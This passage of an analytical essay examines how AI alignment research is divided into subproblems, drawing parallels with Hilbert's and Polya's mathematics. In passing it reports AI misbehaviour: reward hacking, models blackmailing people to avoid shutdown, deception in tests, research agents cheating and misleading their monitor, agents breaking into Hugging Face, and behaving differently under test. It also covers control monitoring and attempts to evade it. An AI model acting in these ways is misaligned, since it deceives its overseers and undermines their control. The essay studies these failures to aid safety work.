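| Measured failures | Stop a model from stating things it "knows" are false | Better scores, including on tests not used in the search for a method |

### Lists of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, was an early and influential list. At the time, much of the discussion about dangerous AI concerned hypothetical future systems. The paper instead described five problems that researchers could study with the machine learning of the day, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate them:

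- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner has time to check only a little of its work, so it has to learn from limited feedback that it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in a power socket.
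- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in an office and now has to work in a factory.

The list orders the problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. In scalable oversight, the goal is right, but it takes too many resources to check often whether the robot is achieving it. The last two problems can occur even with the right goal, because the robot is still learning or because its surroundings have changed.

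The paper proposes experiments for each problem. One, for scalable oversight, is to teach a program a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while telling it the score in only a random 10% of its attempts. The experiment tests whether it learns almost as fast as a program that always sees its score. Anyone with a computer could try this, and success or failure would be obvious. A program that passes has only learned to balance a pole, but the authors regarded such results as first steps towards overseeing more capable systems.

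The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a different approach with its Alignment Project in July 2025, dividing the agenda by academic subject. The subjects include complexity theory, game theory, cryptography, learning theory and cognitive science, and the agenda presents parts of alignment as questions that specialists in each can recognize. The project offered more than £15 million in research funding, partly to attract people who had never worked on AI.

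A complexity theorist, for example, might ask whether a judge with little computing power can get correct answers from two much more powerful systems that argue with each other. The theorist would count a theorem about this as progress even if nobody had tested it on a real model, whereas a benchmark researcher would want measurements. The agenda doesn't need a single criterion for progress, because each field has its own.

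The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came out of a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China. It groups research by the stage at which the work protects people. Risk assessment measures the dangers of a system, development aims to build a trustworthy system, and control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is in use. It divides development into specifying what the system should do, building one that does it, and verifying that it does.

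The Singapore list covers much more than alignment, and its purpose is partly diplomatic. It identifies research that competing companies and countries would all gain from, such as better ways to measure risk. Its main achievement is agreement on what to study, and it does not specify what result would complete any of the topics.

### Sources of harm

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They start from the ways in which AI could cause severe harm:

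| Source of harm | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person tells the AI to do something harmful | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | The AI may be an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realizing it | The world is complicated |
| Structural risks | Many people and AI systems interact badly, though none is clearly at fault | Nobody can fix it alone |

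Shah and colleagues divide the subject this way because the remedies differ. More careful testing helps against mistakes but much less against an adversary who looks for the case the testers missed. They therefore concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice to deal with much of the third category, and think the fourth needs new institutions and norms rather than changes to a single system.

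A mild example of misalignment is an AI that, when asked to buy cinema tickets, hacks into the booking system and takes seats other people have reserved. The user never asked for this, and the AI could know the user wouldn't want it.

DeepMind proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that isn't disposed to do such things. This raises the problem of scalable oversight again, since people can reward the right behaviour only if they can recognize it. DeepMind's approach, which it calls amplified oversight, aims to let people judge each answer as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons for giving it. AI systems would help by pointing out flaws in one another's work.

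The second line of defence is designed for the case where the first has failed. The company treats its own model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. To test the defence, a team plays the part of a hostile model and tries to get past the monitor. It counts as progress if the team fails, although a future model might be more inventive than the team.

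Under this division, Carlsmith's rogue AI counts as misalignment and the doomsday cult's obedient AI as misuse, so solving alignment in his sense would leave the other three sources of harm. DeepMind's plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, which is less capable than the AI in Carlsmith's definition. He also sees a good case for concentrating on this earlier stage, because such systems could already help with the safety of the next ones.

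### The steps of a safety argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where accidents kill people. The argument has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. Unlike a list, this kind of division requires someone to explain why the smaller claims would be enough to establish the main one.

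In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute published such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, a method that Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins.

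A debate over the sum of a million numbers shows why a weak judge might be enough. Debater A claims that the total is 52,340,118, and debater B disagrees. A must then state the total of each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, so B picks that half and A splits it again. After 20 rounds a single number is left, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge can look up that number instead of adding up the whole list. The debater who is right about the total can win by playing well.

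The safety case rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest while the company uses it.
4. The company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

Each claim has open problems. The first fails if an agent deliberately avoids trying its best arguments during training, so that it never learns to use them. The fourth excludes jobs in which a single wrong answer could cause a catastrophe.

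The second claim depends on whether lies are easy to expose. In the example, B could always tell which half was wrong. But a dishonest debater might break a false claim into a thousand plausible steps so that neither side can find the false one. If B has to guess, B exposes the lie only about once in a thousand tries. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new debate rules to prevent this. They proved that an honest debater then needs about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided that the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability. This is progress on the second claim because researchers now have a theorem, with a condition they can examine, where before they had only a hope.

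OpenAI took up safety cases in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and gets rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

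The guidelines have three technical parts, which The Indian Express lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn a reward, and penalize models that exploit the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward could learn to hide what it is thinking.
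- **Containment.** Developers should keep models in sealed-off computer systems and let other models try to break out of them, in order to find the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect harmful actions, alert a person on duty and pause the run if necessary. Developers should store records in a form that nobody can alter, including the model.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

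Seven weeks later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company has also asked outsiders to examine parts of the argument. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

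1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried to do so during use inside the company.
4. If they did, their reasoning would give them away.

The claims depend on one another. The third needs the fourth, because finding no attempts inside the company is good evidence only if monitors would have noticed one. The second needs some assurance that models don't behave better when they recognize a test. The argument may survive if the first claim fails, because a model with a bad incentive could still get caught. Apollo can report that a claim is false or that it lacked the evidence to judge, and either would be useful.

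Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, calls the four organizations good choices. But he thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He was more positive about the September guidelines. He wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether they would be enough, but that fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

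A more basic doubt is whether the engineers' method applies to AI at all. Long (2026) raises it in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, a little-noticed post by a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York. Early on, these engineers draw a boundary between the system and its environment and specify the conditions in which the system will operate. Both are fairly clear for a driverless train. For a highly capable AI, Long argues, these steps raise unsolved scientific questions about what an agent is. For instance, it is hard to say where an agent ends if it can write other programs and run them on other people's computers. If Long is right, we can't yet state the main claim of such a safety case exactly, let alone divide it.

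### Measured failures

One can also begin with bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, did this for ten failures. For each of them there are public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The ten are:

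- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a model fulfils a harmful request because someone has disguised it
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in a document that it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, in which it makes claims that its source doesn't support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

AI agents did the research, as OpenAI had planned in 2023. Agents also outperformed human researchers in an earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, co-authored that study.

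In the August study, five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models. Each agent went through the same cycle many times:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, and chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it could not adjust the explanation afterwards.
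3. A monitoring program checked the code. It rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark questions for training.
4. The agent trained a small model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion adjustable numbers, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agent never saw.

The score for a benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes:

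closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks by the geometric mean, so an agent can't do well by solving two and neglecting the third. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 0.4, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.57.

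According to Anthropic's own summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A measured failure is therefore a useful subproblem only if there are several different ways to measure it.

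#### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for methods and paid them for up to eight hours each. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas on seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, against about four human ideas, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues mention both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

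For deception, the size of the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The cost comparison is clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, while a proposal that takes a researcher eight hours costs $1,200. In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that human ideas added little, at least on problems that a program can score.

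#### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Others tried to imitate the format of a benchmark or to mislead the monitor about what they were doing. Only one cheating method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The agents mostly revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

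The methods may have preserved general ability less well than claimed. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that ignores some instructions is also a little less aligned with its users.

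In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents had 60 hours to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. They tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on Petri with about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72% after the full training. The experiment is closer to Carlsmith's hope that one generation of AI will help make the next one safe. But Petri was both the target and the measure, so the result is weaker evidence about other situations.

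The study's largest limit is its choice of problems. Chen and colleagues picked failures for which a benchmark can measure whether a fix works, and they contrast these with scalable oversight, which has no such test. The agents would have nothing to optimize for a new or very rare failure, and such failures could be the dangerous ones in a more capable model. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training for which OpenAI wants safety cases.

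## When does solving a part bring the whole goal closer?

The AI agents in the August study could work only on failures that a program can score. Whether such work helps with other failures depends on how a part of a problem relates to the whole, which mathematicians have thought about for much longer. Hilbert and others recommended starting with easier problems. Some alignment researchers think their field has taken this advice too far and now neglects the problem that matters.

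### Easier problems

In his 1900 address, before he listed his problems, Hilbert said that when mathematicians fail to answer a question, the reason is perhaps in most cases that they have not solved, or not completely solved, some simpler problem. "All depends, then, on finding out these easier problems", he said, and on solving them with concepts "capable of generalization". He also warned that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. One of his examples was Fermat's claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Nobody had proved it by 1900, but Ernst Kummer's attempts had led him to ideal numbers, which became central to number theory.

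The mathematician George Polya turned similar advice into a list of questions in *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook for students. Can you solve an easier related problem? Can you solve part of the problem, or keep one part of the condition and drop the rest?

Polya gives two examples of how solving one problem can help with another. The equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 becomes y² − 13y + 36 = 0 if we write y for x². The solutions for y, 4 and 9, give x = ±2 and x = ±3. The two equations are equivalent, because solving either one solves the other. In the second example, we find the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c by starting with the diagonal of a flat rectangle, √(a² + b²). The rectangle problem is less ambitious. Setting c = 0 in the box's formula gives the rectangle's diagonal, but going from the rectangle to the box takes a second use of Pythagoras' theorem, which gives √(a² + b²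 + c²). Most subproblems in research are of this less ambitious kind, so their value depends on whether someone can find the missing step.

Polya warns that working on an easier problem takes time away from the original one, and that a series of small changes can turn a problem into a different one. For example, if we replace x² = 9 with x = 3, we lose the solution −3. If we then replace x = 3 with x² = 3x, we add 0, which does not solve the original equation.

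A benchmark for AI models can be too loose or too strict. A model might pass a test for sycophancy and still flatter people outside tests, or lose points for agreeing with a user who is right. A researcher who improves the score may therefore be solving a slightly different problem from reducing sycophancy.

### Plans that miss the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether each of several research plans, if it worked, would solve a difficulty he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly extend to many new areas, but its good behaviour will not carry over to them.

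He uses human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but human abilities then grew through culture and textbooks rather than genes, and people invented birth control. An AI system might likewise gain most of its abilities outside the training that had made it behave well.

One plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting. Soares thinks this assumes the hard part, since nobody knows how to keep an AI truthful through the turn. He doesn't think anyone could even keep a powerful AI aimed at a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might decode vision very well, then become useless once the animals started doing abstract mathematics.

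He is less critical of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and wants more of it. But he thinks its researchers aim at modest targets, and that their progress is "consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets".

In the gas problem, someone could keep proving new theorems without getting closer to the goal. The time that Lanford's theorem covers shrinks as the collision rate grows, so repeatedly doubling that time would never be enough to derive the equations of a fluid.

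Suppose a goal has four necessary parts. Three have a 90% chance of success and the fourth has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the whole succeeds with probability 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%. Making the three easy parts certain raises this only to 10%, whereas raising the hard part's chance to 20% doubles the whole's chance to about 15%. So if the parts are independent, people should work on the hard one. But Hilbert thought that solving the easier problems often makes the hard one solvable. If so, the parts are not independent, and work on the easy ones also raises the hard part's 10% chance.

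Soares says that solving his problem is necessary but not sufficient, that he supports work on other real problems, and that he has probably misrepresented some of his colleagues. Several of them don't share his premise. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, for example, thinks a sharp left turn is unlikely and works on the situations he does expect. Nobody can test the premise yet, because the turn is supposed to happen in systems more capable than any now available.

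John Wentworth, whose research Soares singled out as an attempt on the real problem, explained in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) why a field might drift towards easy work. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

In Wentworth's main example, two newcomers each get a few months of funding. Alice works on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on something easier and gets results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone making a mistake. Wentworth adds that people who glimpse the hard problem and see no way to start tend to go back to an easier one, with a reason that sounds good, such as that partial progress is still useful.

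The selection argument convincingly explains why a field would look busy whether or not its work mattered. As Wentworth admits, it doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. His essay assumes they are, because arguing against every agenda would take hundreds of pages. His claim about flinching is weaker. He says people who flinch will always find some rationalization, so any defence of an easier problem looks like evidence against the person who makes it.

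### Cannonballs without air

Some simplified problems keep the hard part of the original. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended working on such problems in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI, Soares's institute, published in October 2018. It is set in a world with aircraft but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso can't see what this has to do with reaching the Moon, because nobody plans to fire a spacecraft from a cannon.

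The problem takes a few lines to solve with Newton's mechanics. In a time t, the ball falls a distance gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball moves sideways at speed v, the ground curves away beneath it by about v²t²/(2R), where R is the Earth's radius. The ball never gets closer to the ground if the two distances are equal, which happens when v² = gR, so v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. Air would stop a real cannonball, but the same mechanics gives the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth for good, about 11.2 kilometres per second.

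Beth offers several reasons for working on the ideal cannonball:

- Anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.
- Mathematicians already have good tools for cannonballs, and can say exactly why a given shot hits the ground.
- The question is precise enough for one person to prove another wrong. A designer with a complicated flowchart can always reply that his rocket won't have that problem.

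She also admits that the work may turn out not to matter, and says it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

We learn more from failing at a simplified problem than from solving it. If we can't find the diagonal of a rectangle, we can't find that of a box, but we could have a formula for the rectangle and still be far from one for the box. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* objects that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, since many of the other problems were at least as difficult. A more basic weakness of Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is that readers already know that orbits matter for spaceflight. The story explains what he thinks about alignment, but it doesn't show that the mathematics his institute studied will be as useful for alignment as Newtonian mechanics was for spaceflight.

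### In defence of incremental work

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied to Soares that researchers should find the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand and work on those, even though no single one covers the whole problem. Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant that one should be able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular plans, not that it had to be formal. Wentworth largely accepted this.

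In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was coming back to run the centre and called its research an ambitious bet that "attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on", so he isn't defending easy work. ARC aims to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, and to use those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. It also reports that progress on concrete technical problems has clarified its overall picture, which has led to more technical progress. Hilbert expected easier problems to help in this way, though the evidence here is ARC's account of its own work.

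In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic argues for experiments on current models. Early in 2025 he worried that reinforcement learning was making models deceptive. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid shutdown. Anthropic responded with fairly simple additions to its training, including examples of good behaviour and new practice tasks. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, agentic misalignment (harmful actions like these by AI agents) "went to essentially 0".

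Leike doesn't think this solves the larger problem. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce, so he says they are working "on easy mode". But he stands by the plan behind OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was to build a trustworthy AI researcher first. He argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

This is a less ambitious problem in Polya's sense, and it leaves the missing step to the AI. Wentworth had already objected to such plans in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, where he says that people most often avoid the hard parts by handing them to a future AI. Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and thinks a huge amount of such research could help automate the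 more conceptual work safely.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) favours experiments but argues that alignment is not yet good enough for AI to take over the work. It also rejects the view that we lack only one clever idea, and predicts that progress will take "multiple iterations of empirical experiments".

The two sides agree more about today's models than about future ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". They disagree about whether this alignment will still help when people can no longer follow what the models do.

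### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four things to check before counting a solved part as progress:

1. The part has a clear way to fail.
2. Its results supply what the next part assumes.
3. Researchers state what it leaves out.
4. Its method carries over to harder cases.

The derivation of the fluid equations and Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment make a useful pair of test cases.

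Loschmidt's reversed gas clearly refuted the claim that Boltzmann's equation holds for every starting state. Tests for agentic misalignment can also produce clear failures, such as a model blackmailing someone, but a pass is harder to interpret. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n, because at that rate n clean trials in a row happen about 5% of the time. After a thousand clean trials, the rate could therefore still be about three per thousand. This estimate assumes the trials resemble real use, but a model that recognizes tests could pass any number of them and still misbehave in use.

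The second condition held up the gas problem for decades, because Lanford's theorem covered too short a time to supply what Caflisch's needed.

In Leike's plan, the next part is an AI researcher that people can trust. The methods that reduced blackmail rely on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. But research often involves what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, which depend on judgements that are hard to score, and his team made little progress on these despite working on them for much of 2025. He replies that people can follow the work of a human-level researcher because alignment research is their own field, and that they can measure progress in many parts of it. That may be enough to make the AI researcher trustworthy, but it wouldn't be enough for a superintelligence, whose work people could not follow, so the plan depends on the AI researcher to solve that problem.

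Both cases mostly meet the third condition. The fluid theorems are explicitly limited to smooth flows of a dilute gas, though the headlines left this out. Leike calls his main measure "very imperfect", says he can't speak for other companies' models when it comes to recognizing tests, and warns that it would be easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude. But a theorem's hypotheses list everything it assumes, so a reader can work out which cases it leaves open. A reader can't do this with a set of tests, because it leaves out every situation the testers didn't think of.

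The fourth condition is the hardest to judge, because a method may carry over to some problems and not to others. Deng and Hani's method for long times carried over from waves to hard balls and short-range forces, after much new work, but it doesn't carry over to liquids. Lanford's proof avoided the difficulty of long times, yet his successors still use its collision histories. So solving a part that avoids the difficulty can still help later, though in this case it took almost fifty years.

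For AI, the direction that matters is ability. Anthropic's methods worked on several successive models, and those in the August study also worked on somewhat larger models. This is good evidence for modest increases in ability, but it doesn't bear directly on Soares's turn, which would be a sudden change. Leike wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's best model, but six months later agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in involved different models in a different setting, so it doesn't refute his result for Claude, but it counts against assuming that good audit scores carry over from one generation of agents to the next.

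### Where the comparison breaks down

Studying a gas doesn't change how it behaves. The balls collide by the same rule in every proof, so Lanford's theorem needed no new check in 2024. AI models, however, may act differently when they recognize a test, and their developers keep changing them. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model then recognized tests less often and also behaved better, so in that case at least, good scores didn't come from the model's awareness of tests. But Anthropic had to look inside the model to estimate the effect, and each new model needs a new check.

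Hilbert also set no deadline. He spoke of coming centuries and thought that each age solves the problems of the last or drops them as profitless. The historian Jeremy Gray counts the sixth problem among Hilbert's "whole programmes of research", and work on a programme can wait. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because AI is starting to speed up AI research. Leike expects that AI abilities might then improve much faster and leave little time to align a superintelligence. Polya's first risk, the time taken from the original problem, is therefore more serious in alignment. Solving an easier problem that helps with the original one only after fifty years is a success in mathematics but might come too late for alignment.

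The outcome may also depend heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks political will and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is one person's estimate, but it is a reason to work on the hard and easy parts at the same time.

Proofs and experiments also combine differently. If one theorem establishes the hypotheses of another, the combined result is certain as long as both proofs are correct. Even when the gap between two successful experiments is small, they support a conclusion about the untested cases between them only if the systems are similar enough.

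Checking is different too. Independent experts such as Bodineau and his colleagues could check the long-time proof, but a reader's comment under Leike's essay warns that automated alignment research might lose this protection. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. The comment adds that people can't check only the judgements that might go wrong, because these run through the whole of the research, from how to write the code to which results look interesting. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch accidental errors but not errors that all the copies share.

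A wrong verdict is also far more dangerous for AI alignment than for the sixth problem. Mathematicians who call the sixth problem solved too early may lose interest in liquids, but someone can correct the record later. If a company wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI is aligned, it may not get the chance to correct its mistake. Christiano accepts this, although he disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and that there may be no agreement about the danger until it is already serious.

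A mathematician who is unsure about a proof can wait for the referees, but in AI alignment an unclear verdict can also do harm. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that experiments on successive models will by default leave people unsure whether their methods work on much more capable ones. It warns that "ambiguity could be fatal" because developers would then have to choose between taking the risk and holding the system back.
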